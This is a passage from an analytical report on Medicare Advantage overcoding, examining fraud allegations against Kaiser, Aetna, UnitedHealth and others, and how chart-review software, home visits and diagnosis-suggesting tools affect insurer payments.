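A person who read the knee record before suggesting malnutrition would probably have noticed the problem. To that extent, the software did produce errors that human review would have prevented, and it could repeat them across every patient in a region. But Kaiser allegedly knew about the problem, and its own staff listed the delay between running an algorithm and seeing the patient as a weakness of the programmes. Checking the latest visit before sending a suggestion would have fixed much of it, but would also have reduced the number of suggestions. There is a reasonable case for blaming the software for the first few of these mistakes,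 but it weakens the longer people knew about the flaw and didn't fix it.

People also wrote bad rules. When Medicare changed how its formula treated hypoxia, a low level of oxygen in the body, Kaiser's Colorado plan looked for patients on oxygen who might have another condition that would raise its payments. Auditors asked the patients' doctors about respiratory failure and obesity hypoventilation syndrome, a breathing disorder that only obese people have. They allegedly suggested the syndrome for patients who weren't obese. The mistake was in the auditors' template, which a Kaiser doctor had helped write.

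### How a suggestion became a diagnosis

None of these searches added a code to the record on its own. Kaiser sent the doctor a "query", a message about a past visit. The doctor could respond with an addendum, a dated addition to the original note. Addenda are legitimate when they correct or clarify the account of the visit. The government alleged that Kaiser used them to add conditions unrelated to the visit, sometimes more than a year later and often without telling the patient. It also alleged that the queries steered doctors toward particular diagnoses, which national standards for queries forbid.

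The doctor's signature was supposed to be the check on the software, but Kaiser allegedly made it hard to withhold. A doctor in Northern California who thought a suggestion was wrong had to submit a written justification, called a "stop prompt", for other staff to approve, or the suggestion would come back. In 2012, the region picked four conditions, including malnutrition and hardening of the aorta, and set an expected rate for each at every facility. Forty percent of a facility's performance money depended on how well it found those four conditions, and the other 60 percent on how well it refreshed old diagnoses.

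A target for how common a disease should be is especially revealing, because whether a patient has malnutrition is a medical question that can't depend on how many of the facility's other patients have it. A facility below its expected rate may have been missing real cases, and comparing facilities is a sensible way to find out. But once money depends on reaching the rate, doctors have a reason to agree with weak suggestions, whether a person or software made them.

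By 2012, Kaiser's Northern California region had refreshed 99.2 percent of the diagnoses on its lists. Kaiser gave high achievers awards such as bottles of champagne, and some of them had reached 100 percent. A high rate is not suspicious in itself, because chronic diseases persist. But a list drawn from several years of records should contain some mistakes and some conditions that have cleared up, such as a treated cancer. If doctors were removing those at a normal rate, 99.2 percent seems too high, unless the region left approved removals out of the calculation.

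Osinek told executives in 2011 that more than half of the physicians felt "forced" to add diagnoses they had not considered or treated. She was reporting what doctors had told her, and she stood to gain from her later lawsuit, but she complained two years before filing it.

### Taylor's claims about language software

Another whistleblower, James Taylor, made the most specific claims about NLP in any of these cases. He was a doctor who directed coding for Kaiser's medical group in Colorado and helped chair the national group that shared data-mining methods, so he knew the work firsthand and was partly responsible for it.

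Kaiser Permanente's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Relator Taylor's Third Amended Complaint* (2023) describes Taylor's account in order to attack it. Taylor alleged that the software searched medical records for words indicating a disease. If two coders confirmed a finding, Kaiser called it a "True Positive", and Colorado submitted the code to Medicare without further review. Taylor checked more than 100 of these and found that 10 percent were wrong. He described errors in which a condition appeared on a patient's problem list with no evidence that anyone had treated or managed it at the visit.

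The sample was small. If Taylor drew 100 cases at random and found ten errors, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 6 to 17 percent, and he might not have drawn them at random. The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem. To show that software made coding worse, he would have needed the error rate for codes that people found by reading the same kind of chart.

Still, a 10 percent error rate after two human checks is surprisingly high. In the earlier invented example of a loose threshold, one coder let through 30 false codes along with 95 correct ones. A second coder, working independently, would let through only three of the 30, or about 3 percent of the codes submitted. A rate of 10 percent suggests the two coders were making the same mistakes.

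If Kaiser's coders were all following a rule that accepted a problem list as enough evidence, both coders would approve the same unsupported code, and so would a third. The program would have found the words correctly, and the error would lie in the decision about what counts as evidence. This is only a guess about Kaiser, but it fits the one example Taylor gave better than careless coding or a program that misreads notes.

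Kaiser replied that, at most, Taylor had found ten bad codes in his many years there. Taylor named no patient, doctor or diagnosis, and did not say whether the patients actually had the diseases. He complained about conditions with no "significant" relevance to the visit, but Kaiser said he had cited no rule requiring significant relevance. These are fair objections to the proof, but they don't really answer the suggestion that Kaiser was submitting codes in bulk from a process with a known error rate. Taylor's ten codes came from a check of just over 100.

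### How the law treats a firm that relies on software

Under the False Claims Act, a firm is liable for submitting a wrong code only if it did so "knowingly" and the falsehood was "material", meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. A firm that learns it has been overpaid and knowingly keeps the money can also be liable, which is why a failure to delete wrong codes can lead to a suit.

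"Knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance of the truth and reckless disregard for it, as well as actual knowledge. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to defraud it. In a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that the test depends on what the defendant actually believed. A program has no beliefs in the legal sense, so a court has to consider what the people involved with it knew.

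That produces quite different results for firms with the same software. If an insurer tests a program, fixes the errors it finds and deletes the bad codes, it has a good defence even if some errors remain. Medicare officials acknowledged in 1999 that a plan's certification of its data is not "an absolute guarantee of accuracy". If the insurer's tests show that one code in ten is wrong and it keeps submitting every code, it knows that many are false even though it doesn't know which. A lawyer could reasonably call that reckless. The words "deliberate ignorance" are meant to cover an insurer that never tests the program in the hope of avoiding this problem.

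Materiality was the greater obstacle in Taylor's case. In *Escobar*, a 2016 decision, the Supreme Court said that breaking a rule isn't fraud merely because the government could have refused to pay. If a contract for health services also required American-made staplers, a clinic that used foreign ones would not commit fraud each time it billed. Courts consider whether the government made the rule a condition of payment, whether it usually refuses to pay when someone breaks the rule, and whether the breach is minor, but no single factor is decisive.

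Kaiser Permanente pointed out that Taylor gave no example of Medicare refusing to pay because of the kinds of errors he described. But CMS rarely checks codes, so it will rarely refuse to pay for them, and a defendant can then cite the lack of refusals as a sign that the errors don't matter.

In May 2022, Judge Edward Chen dismissed the parts of Taylor's suit that repeated Osinek's, but he let Taylor continue with the NLP claims about True Positives. In November 2022, Chen dismissed those too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff Taylor's Complaint* (2023) summarises his reasoning. He accepted that the general theory was viable, because an appeals court had already allowed similar claims about insurers that look for codes to add and ignore the ones they should delete. But Taylor hadn't described the errors well enough for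 Chen to tell whether they would have mattered to Medicare. Chen gave him permission to try again.

In November, the judge left standing only the claims that Kaiser's Colorado plan and medical group had submitted codes for diseases the patients did not have. Taylor then filed a more detailed complaint, Kaiser moved to dismiss most of it, and the judge ruled again in June 2023. The two Colorado organisations filed answers the next month, so at least part of Taylor's case continued. No trial decided whether the NLP codes were false.

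In the same November ruling, the judge dismissed Taylor's claims against Kaiser's national health plan. Taylor had alleged that the plan took part in projects to increase revenue, and the judge wrote that "[l]ooking for ways to increase revenue is not in and of itself illegal." A revenue target can lead a firm to search its charts, and so cause the extra codes, without breaking any law. The government's complaint was more specific, naming the department that set the targets and several people who worked there. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the court allowed part of that complaint to proceed.

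### The Kaiser settlement

In January 2026, five Kaiser organisations agreed to pay $556 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. The settlement covers the additions to medical records from 2009 to 2018 and certain claims from Osinek's and Taylor's suits. The whistleblowers' share is $95 million. The announcement mentions "various mechanisms" for mining patients' medical histories but does not mention language software. It states that the claims are allegations only and that there has been "no determination of liability".

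In a statement quoted in the Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026), Kaiser said the agreement "contains no admission of wrongdoing" and concerns "historical" documentation practices. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, in *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million*, calls it the largest False Claims Act settlement over MA risk scores to date. The firm adds that nobody has announced a corporate integrity agreement, under which a company accepts outside monitoring for several years. Georgetown Law reports, however, that Kaiser agreed to other corrective measures.

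The size of the payment doesn't show how strong the evidence was. Kaiser paid $556 million, a little over half of the $1 billion that the government said it had received for the added diagnoses. The False Claims Act allows triple damages, so Kaiser could have owed around $3 billion, plus penalties, if it had lost on every diagnosis. A firm with a fairly good defence might settle to avoid that risk. The government might accept much less than it could win because proving its case on half a million diagnoses would take years.

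### Independent Health and a vendor paid by results

Kaiser used its own staff and targets, while Independent Health, an insurer in western New York, used a subsidiary called DxID. The Justice Department alleged in 2021 that DxID searched medical records after visits and asked doctors for information to support more diagnoses, and that it submitted codes the records did not justify. In return, DxID allegedly received up to 20 percent of the additional Medicare payments. The case ended in 2024 with a settlement that Bass, Berry & Sims put at $100 million.

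A fee of this kind encourages the vendor to look for codes to add, even without written instructions. A new payment category is worth $3,400 on average, so a 20 percent share is $680. The vendor earns nothing for deleting an unsupported code unless the contract pays separately for deletions, because no one would offer it 20 percent of a repayment. Without separate payment, it loses money on any time it spends looking for codes to delete. It also has little reason to reject a doubtful addition, except to the extent that it must return its fee after an audit or fears being sued.

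The fee also affects which charts are worth reviewing. If each review costs $34, a vendor that keeps $680 per new category must find one in every 20 charts to break even, while the insurer would need one in every 100. A vendor on commission may therefore search fewer charts than the insurer would, though cheaper software lowers the break-even rate for both in the same proportion.

A program trained on codes that had earned commission could also become biased toward high-paying, weakly supported diagnoses. Nothing in the allegations above suggests that DxID trained a program this way, and any such bias would still result from payment terms that people at the insurer and the vendor had agreed on.

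### Aetna and UnitedHealth

Other cases concern what an insurer does when its chart reviews don't support codes it has already submitted. The Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* reports one such settlement, from March 2026. For the 2015 payment year, Aetna paid coders to read members' charts and list every condition the charts supported. It then submitted the codes that doctors had missed. The government alleged that the same reviews had failed to support some codes Aetna had already submitted, and that Aetna left those codes in place and kept the money.

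These coders were told to look for everything, so their search wasn't limited to profitable findings. Aetna allegedly made that selection afterwards, using some of the results and ignoring the rest. Of the $117.7 million settlement, $106.2 million was for this conduct, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve Allegations*. The government described human coders, and neither announcement mentions artificial intelligence.

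The remaining $11.5 million was for morbid obesity codes in the payment years 2018 to 2023. Aetna allegedly submitted these codes, or failed to delete them, for people whose recorded BMI was inconsistent with the diagnosis. A simple program could have compared the two and listed the mismatches for someone to check. Kaiser's algorithms allegedly used BMI for the opposite purpose, to suggest obesity diagnoses that weren't on record.

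As in the Kaiser case, the settlement did not determine whether the insurer was liable. The whistleblower in the obesity part of the case, a former Aetna coding auditor, received about $2 million. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted in its copy of the Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve Allegations* that Aetna had refused "appropriate integrity obligations". Aetna therefore paid without accepting the monitoring that the inspector general wanted.

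UnitedHealth fought a similar accusation instead of settling, and the result shows how hard these cases are to prove. The government alleged that the company used chart reviews to add codes but ignored signs that existing codes were unsupported. In February 2018, Judge Michael Fitzgerald dismissed some counts because the government had not adequately shown materiality, but he let it revise them, according to a law firm's summary, AGG's *A Second Judge Gives United Health A Partial FCA Victory*. In 2025, a court-appointed special master recommended a ruling for UnitedHealth for lack of evidence, though the recommendation does not bind the judge.

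Chart reviews are hard to use as proof that a code is false. If a coder reads one chart and doesn't list a diabetes diagnosis that a doctor reported, another record may still support it. To prove that none does, someone has to check every record that could, which is an enormous job for human reviewers when there are millions of codes.

Software would make the job cheaper for both sides. An insurer could have a program search all of a patient's charts for support and send only the unsupported codes to a person, which would make it harder for the insurer to argue that checking was impractical. The program's records might also show which codes it found no support for and who had seen the results. Those records would be much better evidence of what the insurer knew than a coder's failure to list diabetes, which might give a cautious insurer a reason not to run the search.

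### What lawsuits tend to miss

These cases are strong evidence that some insurers aimed to upcode before they had modern tools, provided that the government quoted their documents fairly. They are much weaker evidence of how often software makes unintended errors. The False Claims Act requires knowledge, so lawyers look for a manager who set a target or ignored a warning. If a program misread thousands of notes and no one had reason to suspect it, there would be little basis for a fraud case, and the insurer might repay the money after an audit. Fraud cases will therefore include many human decisions even if innocent software errors are common.

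The people who bring the suits add to this tendency. Osinek was a coder, Taylor directed coding, and the Aetna whistleblower audited codes. They could describe instructions, meetings and unanswered complaints, but they might not have known why a program ranked one chart above another or how its developers had trained it. Someone who did know might not recognise the result as a Medicare violation.

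The materiality test also filters out some software errors. In November 2022, the court let Taylor proceed with claims about diseases that didn't exist, but not with claims about codes that merely broke the coding guidelines. The error he attributed to the NLP program was of the second kind, since the patient may well have had the disease but the visit didn't support the code. A program could make that error constantly without the error showing up often in successful lawsuits.

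The government also chose the most damaging emails from a very large collection to quote in its complaint, and Kaiser never had to put them in context at a trial. Some Kaiser employees called the year-end rush to add diagnoses the "dash for cash", which could be an accurate description or a cynical joke. The targets, bonus formulas and restrictions on which patients' records to search are better evidence than such phrases, because they governed what people and programs did.

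Finally, most of the conduct in these cases took place before insurers could have used large language models. The last payment years in Aetna's obesity case are the closest to an exception, but the government described no conduct in those years that required one. Taylor filed his complaint in October 2014, and it stayed sealed until 2021. At that pace, a complaint filed today about an insurer's language model would become public in about 2033.

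## Differences between insurers and between methods

Coding intensity varies enormously between insurers, even though Cotiviti, IQVIA and other vendors sell chart-review software to any insurer that will pay for it. Much of the money from coding also comes from home visits and check-ups rather than from searching text. This suggests that an insurer's strategy matters more than its access to software. But nobody outside the insurers knows which programs each one uses or how, which weakens the argument considerably.

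### The spread between insurers

MedPAC estimated 2024 coding intensity for each organisation with at least 25,000 members in its analysis. Among the ten largest, which cover 81 percent of MA members, intensity ranged from about 8 percent below traditional Medicare to about 20 percent above. Eight organisations, large and small, were more than 20 percent above.

CMS's 5.9 percent deduction offsets coding about 6 percent above traditional Medicare, so insurers below that level lose money from it. About half of the organisations, with 16 percent of members, were below that level. Eight of the ten largest exceeded the deduction by at least 5 percentage points, and the other two did not exceed it.

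The insurers that the deduction penalises are therefore mostly small, with about a fifth as many members on average as the others. Large insurers may code more heavily because they can spread the fixed costs of software and home-visit programmes over more members. Heavy coding could also help make an insurer large, because it pays for extra benefits that attract members. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* found that large plans already coded more heavily in 2014, as did HMOs and provider-owned plans.

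MedPAC's estimates probably vary more between insurers than coding actually does. An insurer estimated at 8 percent below traditional Medicare probably has members who are healthier than their age, sex and Medicaid status suggest, which MedPAC's method would count as light coding. The less likely explanation is that its doctors record fewer diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare, who have almost no financial reason to record them. Some of the insurers with the highest estimates may likewise have members who are sicker than those characteristics suggest. These differences in health partly cancel out in a national average, but not in the figure for a single insurer.

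Even after adjustment for health using death rates, the 2014 estimates of coding intensity ranged from 3.4 to 12.7 percent among the eight largest insurers and from 1.1 to 22.2 percent among the 20 largest contracts. Insurers often hold several contracts, so the wider range among contracts may mean that coding also varies within insurers, even though an insurer's contracts presumably share software. But some of those 20 contracts may belong to insurers outside the largest eight, and smaller groups vary more anyway. The range among the largest insurers was about 9 percentage points in 2014 and 28 in 2024. The methods used for the two years are too different to tell how much of that increase is real, but coding clearly varied widely among insurers before language models existed.

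### Who received the extra revenue

According to *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage*, UnitedHealth Group's average risk score in 2021 was 0.28 higher than it would have been with traditional Medicare's coding. The difference for MA as a whole was 0.19, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. UnitedHealth's extra revenue was an estimated $13.9 billion, or 42 percent of the total for all insurers.

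UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, had 27 percent of MA members that year. Without it, the average difference falls from 0.19 to about 0.16. UnitedHealth therefore coded much more heavily than the other insurers, but most of the extra coding would remain without it.

AJMC reports that the study did not control for differences between contracts in members' age, sex, region or institutional status, a weakness similar to that of MedPAC's estimates. UnitedHealth denies that Medicare overpays it and says that it uses the payments for benefits and lower premiums, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why UnitedHealth’s Medicare Advantage program is under attack*. Richard Kronick, who led the study, instead thinks that an insurer's success in MA depends largely on how aggressively it codes, rather than on the quality or efficiency of its care, according to Fortune's *Medicare Advantage’s diagnosing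 tactics made insurers like UnitedHealthGroup $33 billion richer* (2025).

UnitedHealth is a poor example of what strategy can do with tools that everyone can buy, because it owns Optum. MedPAC cites Optum in its account of plans and vendors that appear to use artificial intelligence to pick out profitable charts. Optum also owns medical practices, which in some counties provide more than 35 percent of primary care. UnitedHealth's high scores could come from better software, from its influence over doctors, or from home visits, and the revenue estimates can't separate these causes.

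Kaiser is at the other end, coding only slightly more intensely than traditional Medicare in 2021, according to the study. Yet the government alleged that Kaiser had language software in every region and paid bonuses for finding diagnoses. This suggests that neither the software nor an aggressive strategy guarantees high scores. Kaiser may have cut back after 2018, when the alleged conduct ended, or its members may be unusually healthy.

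### How insurers use chart review

KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* (2025) found that 62 percent of MA members, or about 18 million people, had at least one chart review record in 2022. For 17 percent of members, a chart review added a diagnosis that raised the insurer's payment and did not appear on any record from a provider. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only through chart review brought insurers $24 billion in 2023, about 6 percent of all MA payments.

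The figures for the largest insurers are below. The last column divides the third by the second.

| Insurer | Members with a chart review record | Members with an added diagnosis that raised payment | Additions per member with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centene | 73% | 26% | 36% |
| UnitedHealth | 77% | 23% | 30% |
| CVS Health | 86% | 19% | 22% |
| Elevance | 82% | 19% | 23% |
| Humana | 34% | 9% | 26% |
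| Kaiser | 27% | 4% | 15% |

An insurer can add more diagnoses by reviewing more members or by finding more among those it reviews. How many members it reviews is mostly a business decision, though cheaper software makes more reviews worthwhile. Better software should increase how much the reviews find. Insurers differ in both, but they differ more in the share of members with a review record. Humana's reviews added a diagnosis about as often as those of CVS and Elevance, but the share of its members with a review record was less than half as large.

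KFF suggests that some insurers may use more targeted reviews, and that others may lack the capacity to invest in tools. Humana's reviews didn't succeed more often than other insurers' reviews, as they should have if Humana were better at choosing charts. But Humana may have found many missing diagnoses through health risk assessments first, leaving fewer for chart review. The records also probably omit searches that find nothing to add or delete, so an insurer could run a program over every chart it holds and still appear in the table as a light user of chart review.

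How often insurers delete diagnoses is better evidence of their strategy. More than 99 percent of the 2016 chart reviews that the HHS Office of Inspector General examined added diagnoses. KFF also found few deletions in 2022, when reviews removed a payable condition for just over 1 percent of members. Among the largest insurers, only Kaiser deleted conditions for more than 1 percent of its members. It did so for almost 4 percent, about the same share as had a condition added. Smaller insurers seem to have deleted conditions more often than most large ones.

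The same program can find codes to add and codes to delete, so software quality probably doesn't explain why one insurer adds codes about as often as it deletes them and another adds them more than 20 times as often as it deletes them. Different instructions would easily explain it. However, KFF left out cases in which an insurer replaced an entire record, so it may have missed some deletions. Kaiser was also already defending the government's lawsuit by 2022, which could have made it more careful.

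### Health risk assessments and home visits

Insurers can do health risk assessments without searching any text, so whatever part of the extra coding comes from these assessments doesn't require chart-review software.

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Companies Leveraged Chart Reviews and Health Risk Assessments* (2021) estimated that $9.2 billion in 2017 payments came from diagnoses that appeared only on a chart review or an assessment. Chart reviews accounted for about $6.7 billion and assessments for $2.6 billion, including $2.1 billion from assessments in members' homes. Of the 162 companies that received such payments, 30 received them only from assessments and six only from chart reviews.

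Twenty of the companies received a share of the payments more than 25 percent higher than their share of members. One of them received 40 percent of the payments with 22 percent of the members. It received about a third of the payments from chart reviews and more than half of those from assessments, and it conducted nearly all of its assessments in members' homes.

The inspector general repeated part of this work in *Questionable Use of Health Risk Assessments Continues To Drive Up Payments to Plans by Billions* (2024), estimating that diagnoses found only on assessments, or on chart reviews linked to them, brought insurers $7.5 billion in 2023. Twenty companies with half of all members received 80 percent of that money. Eight of the 20 mainly ran plans for people who are also on Medicaid. CMS requires those plans to carry out assessments, which explains part of the concentration.

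Payments from home visits and linked chart reviews were even more concentrated. They totaled $4.7 billion, and one company with 28 percent of members received about two-thirds of it. The 137 companies outside the top 20 covered half of all members and received about $495 million. The leading company received roughly 11 times as much per member as those 137 companies. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth Group tops list of Medicare Advantage insurers* (2024) identifies UnitedHealth as the largest recipient of the payments the inspector general questioned.

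Any large insurer could hire nurses to visit members, either directly or through companies that supply them. The gap between the leading company and the rest therefore suggests a decision about how hard to pursue diagnoses this way. A company spokesperson said in Becker's *Medicare Advantage plans made $7.5B from ‘questionable’ assessments in 2023* that the visits lead to needed care for the vast majority of patients. The inspector general did not check medical records, so the diagnoses may have been accurate. But if they were, 1.7 million people had conditions for which the data show no follow-up visit, test or treatment that year.

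MedPAC's estimate for assessments in 2023 is $15 billion, twice the inspector general's. Their figures for home visits are close, at about $3 billion (20 percent of the total) for MedPAC and $3.45 billion for the inspector general. Most of the difference comes from check-ups in doctors' offices, where MedPAC's figure is about $12 billion and the inspector general's is under $3 billion. One likely reason is that the inspector general excluded anyone with more than one assessment. The inspector general also ruled out a diagnosis if it appeared on any other record, including one for a test or medical supplies, while MedPAC checked only records of hospital and physician services.

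On either count, home visits bring in much less than chart review. *The Wall Street Journal* also estimated, according to Becker's, that only about a third of $50 billion in payments for questionable diagnoses between 2018 and 2021 came through home visits. That is about $4 billion a year from home visits. Insurers can therefore make a lot of money without text-reading software, but home visits don't account for most of the extra coding.

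If software had driven recent growth, payments from chart review should have grown faster than payments from home visits. The available figures are only weak evidence that they did, because they come from two sources whose estimates differ. Payments from home visits rose about 64 percent, from $2.1 billion in 2017 to $3.45 billion in 2023. Payments from chart review rose from $6.7 billion to $24 billion, but the $24 billion is MedPAC's estimate and the other three figures are the inspector general's. MedPAC's estimate for assessments was twice the inspector general's for the same year. If its chart-review estimate is also twice as high, the comparable figure is $12 billion and the growth is about 80 percent, not much faster than for home visits.

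### Software behind the visits

A home visit needs a nurse or doctor, but a plan can use software to choose which members to visit. MedPAC describes plans using old claims, risk-score data and prescriptions to find people who probably have a condition that nobody has recorded this year. A prescription for insulin, for example, suggests diabetes. A plan could send its nurses to those people first and tell the nurses what to look for.

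The inspector general's 2024 report found that home assessments brought in an average of $1,869 each, compared with $365 for those in a clinic or other facility. Targeting could explain some of that difference. Some of it probably also arises because the investigators counted only conditions recorded on an assessment and nowhere else. Conditions from an office assessment are more likely to drop out of that count, because the doctor is likely to see the patient again and record them, whereas a visiting nurse may never do so.

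One diagnosis is harder to explain that way. Investigators found 80,130 people for whom an assessment or a linked chart review led to a payment for secondary hyperaldosteronism, a hormone disorder. The diagnosis came from home visits for 74 percent of them and from facility visits for 3 percent. Clinicians usually have less diagnostic equipment in a patient's home, so it would be odd for them to find the disorder so much more often there without a prompt. The prompt could have been software, but a paper checklist or a training session would have had the same effect.

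Software can also search the notes after the visit. Insurers submitted 4.9 million chart reviews linked to assessments, which brought in $1.3 billion of the $7.5 billion. The data don't show how many of these reviews software carried out, so payments from assessments aren't a clean measure of what insurers would earn without software.

### What variation can and can't show

The best evidence that strategy matters comes from doctors who changed employer. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025), who tracked MA members before and after their primary care doctor joined a corporate-owned practice. The members' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five. Neither their use of care nor their prescription-based risk scores rose, so they probably hadn't become sicker. MedPAC has also found that the heaviest-coding organisations are disproportionately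 in California and Florida and more often pay providers a fixed amount per member, typically a share of the plan's revenue.

The 25 percent increase is larger than the entire coding difference at most insurers. It followed a change in the doctor's employer, not an insurer's purchase of a chart-review program. The new owner may have brought its own software along with new pay and targets, but the result at least shows that the organisation a doctor works in can change coding a great deal.

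However, variation between insurers doesn't show how much software added to the total. For example, suppose two insurers raise their risk scores by 4 percent and 16 percent through their own efforts. If both then buy the same program, and it lets each find 50 percent more diagnoses, the increases become 6 percent and 24 percent. Strategy explains why the two insurers differ, but the software produced a third of the extra coding at each and widened the gap between them from 12 points to 18. Someone who compared only the final results might still conclude that the software hardly mattered, because two insurers with the same program had very different increases.

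The assumption that all insurers have similar software is also doubtful. Chart-review programs differ a lot in accuracy, some insurers build their own, and an insurer can buy a good program but run it on very few charts. If the insurers that code most heavily also have the best software, the differences in coding between insurers would partly reflect the software.

### What data on adoption would settle

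Knowing when each insurer adopted its software would help explain these differences as well as the national trend. But to separate the software's effect from that of the insurer's strategy, researchers would also need to know what share of charts each insurer's program searched, what confidence threshold it used for proposing a code, how many proposals coders rejected, and whether it looked for codes to delete. For home visits, they would need to know whether a program chose the member and whether it gave the clinician a list of suspected conditions.

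With those records, researchers could follow insurers that switch vendors. Suppose one vendor's customers code an average of 8 percent above traditional Medicare and another's code 14 percent above. An insurer at 8 percent switches from the first vendor to the second and changes nothing else. If its coding rises towards 14 percent, the product is probably responsible. If it stays near 8 percent, the gap between the two groups more likely comes from the kind of insurer that chooses each vendor.

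An insurer may switch vendors because it wants more codes, which makes the new software's effect hard to isolate. Takeovers pose a similar problem. MedPAC cites a study that found acquisitions accounted for 30 percent of UnitedHealth's entry into new counties between 2012 and 2023. A contract that changes hands may get both the new owner's software and its business strategy, and researchers can separate their effects only if the two arrive at different times. Records of the software's settings would help by showing whether an insurer had also loosened its standards.

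CMS doesn't require insurers to mark which diagnoses came from a health risk assessment, so investigators have to infer the source from procedure codes. The inspector general has recommended that CMS require this marking.

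## Software that proposes diagnoses no clinician has recorded

The best argument that software creates overcoding is about tools that suggest conditions nobody has written down. Without such a tool, a coder might have had nothing to find. By contrast, a program that searches charts can only find what somebody wrote in them, so a person with enough time could have found the same diagnoses.

This software does three jobs, and one product may do all of them. A suspected-condition model uses drugs, laboratory results or past claims to infer that a patient may have an unrecorded condition. A prompt shows a clinician the suspected condition for a decision. A note-writing tool, usually called an ambient AI scribe, uses audio of the visit to draft the record that coders later work from.

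Under Medicare's rules, a software suggestion can't produce a valid code alone, because a clinician has to see the patient and document the diagnosis. But auditors check the code against the clinician's note. If a prompt leads a nurse to write down a disease the patient doesn't have, the code will match the note and may pass an audit.

### One suspected condition, from signal to code

The best-documented example is secondary hyperaldosteronism, a raised level of a hormone linked to high blood pressure. Weaver, McGinty and colleagues (2024), reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, analysed Medicare records, interviewed nurses and doctors, and read internal documents from HouseCalls, the UnitedHealth unit that visits members at home. When a nurse entered a patient's details, the software automatically listed suggested diagnoses in a "diagnosis cart" on the screen. According to the documents,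 it suggested secondary hyperaldosteronism if the patient had a history of heart failure or cirrhosis and also either took certain drugs, such as diuretics, or had swelling from retained fluid. HouseCalls did not require a laboratory test to confirm this diagnosis.

A wrong diagnosis could enter at every step:

| Step | What happened at HouseCalls | How a wrong diagnosis could get in |
|---|---|---|
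| Signal | The nurse entered the patient's history, drugs and symptoms | The patient or an old record is wrong about heart failure |
| Inference | The software applied the rule | Diuretics and swelling are common in heart failure, whatever the hormone level |
| Prompt | The diagnosis appeared in the cart | The nurse considers a disease she knows little about |
| Confirmation | The nurse made the diagnosis, with no test required | She has no result that would give her a reason to refuse |
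| Code | UnitedHealth submitted the diagnosis | Nobody asks whether the condition affects the patient's care |

UnitedHealth made this diagnosis 246,000 times after home visits from 2019 to 2021 and received $450 million for it, or about $1,830 per diagnosis. All other MA insurers together received $42 million. UnitedHealth had 27 percent of MA members, so it collected roughly 29 times as much per member as the rest. Kristen Bell, a nurse practitioner who made HouseCalls visits for seven years, told the reporters she would never have come up with the diagnosis herself. The rule may also explain why HHS OIG found the condition so much more often on home visits than on clinic visits.

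This is about the strongest public evidence that particular codes would not have reached Medicare without software. It isn't conclusive, because HouseCalls also trained its nurses on conditions they could record, and the training documents that describe the cart are from 2023, after the payments in the analysis.

Some of the diagnoses may have been true. UnitedHealth's chief physician, Wyatt Decker, called the condition "vastly underdiagnosed", and heart failure can raise the hormone. But Shweta Bansal, a kidney specialist who studies the disease, told the reporters that doctors treat heart failure the same way with or without this diagnosis. Outpatient coders are allowed to report only conditions that need or affect care, so reporting a true diagnosis could still break the rule.

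The documents describe an if-then rule. Whoever wrote it chose which signs would trigger the suggestion, and someone at the company decided that nurses didn't need a test. The software probably did cause many of these codes, but it did so by applying a rule that people had written.

### What insurers found without such prompts

Humana is a rough comparison, because a spokesman said its home-visit vendors don't use software to suggest diagnoses for its patients. At least one new paying diagnosis that no doctor was treating came out of 39 percent of Humana's home visits, compared with 60 percent of UnitedHealth's. If the spokesman's statement also holds for 2019 to 2021, home visits can produce many such diagnoses without the software. The software might explain some of the gap between the two insurers, though Decker attributes the gap to sicker patients and effective nurses.

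Training can also lead doctors to record conditions they would not have considered. Naysha Isom, a doctor who joined a UnitedHealth medical group near Las Vegas in 2019, said she learned at a training session that she could record signs of bruising as senile purpura. The condition generally needs no treatment, but it brought in about $1,900 a year. UnitedHealth's doctors diagnosed it 28 times as often in patients from the company's MA plans as in patients from traditional Medicare. Software may have prompted some of those diagnoses too, but what Isom described could happen without it.

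Reading a coding rule broadly can greatly affect what insurers are paid, as diabetic cataracts show. Old-age cataracts bring no extra payment, while cataracts caused by diabetes brought up to about $2,900 a year. Insurers or doctors recorded the diabetic kind in 631 of every 10,000 UnitedHealth members, 321 of every 10,000 members of other MA insurers, and 43 of every 10,000 people in traditional Medicare. Some insurers used the diabetic cataract code for anyone with diabetes and any cataract. UnitedHealth Group (2024) replied that CMS guidelines advise this. Eye doctors objected that most of these cataracts come from age, but if UnitedHealth is right, they are partly objecting to the guidelines.

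The guidelines don't justify recording diabetic cataracts for patients who no longer had a cataract or had never had diabetes. The reporters found more than 66,000 MA patients who received the diagnosis after cataract surgery. A HouseCalls nurse recorded diabetic cataracts and nerve damage for Gloria Lee, a retired accountant, although a diabetes test at the same visit was negative. A simple program could have stopped these errors by comparing the diagnosis with the surgery claim or the test result.

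### The artery-screening device

HouseCalls nurses also carried the QuantaFlo, a portable device that measures blood flow to the fingers or toes. They used it to look for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the blood vessels, so the suspected diagnosis came from a sensor instead of the patient's records. A HouseCalls manual advised nurses to diagnose the disease from the device's results. Managers at Signify, a home-visit company that CVS Health owns, told nurses in a 2020 email that they had to test patients of most insurers. CVS says the email was unclear and did not reflect its policy.

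The Food and Drug Administration says the device is an aid to diagnosis, not a stand-alone test. UnitedHealth Group also describes it as an aid to clinicians, and Decker said the company expected them to use their judgement.

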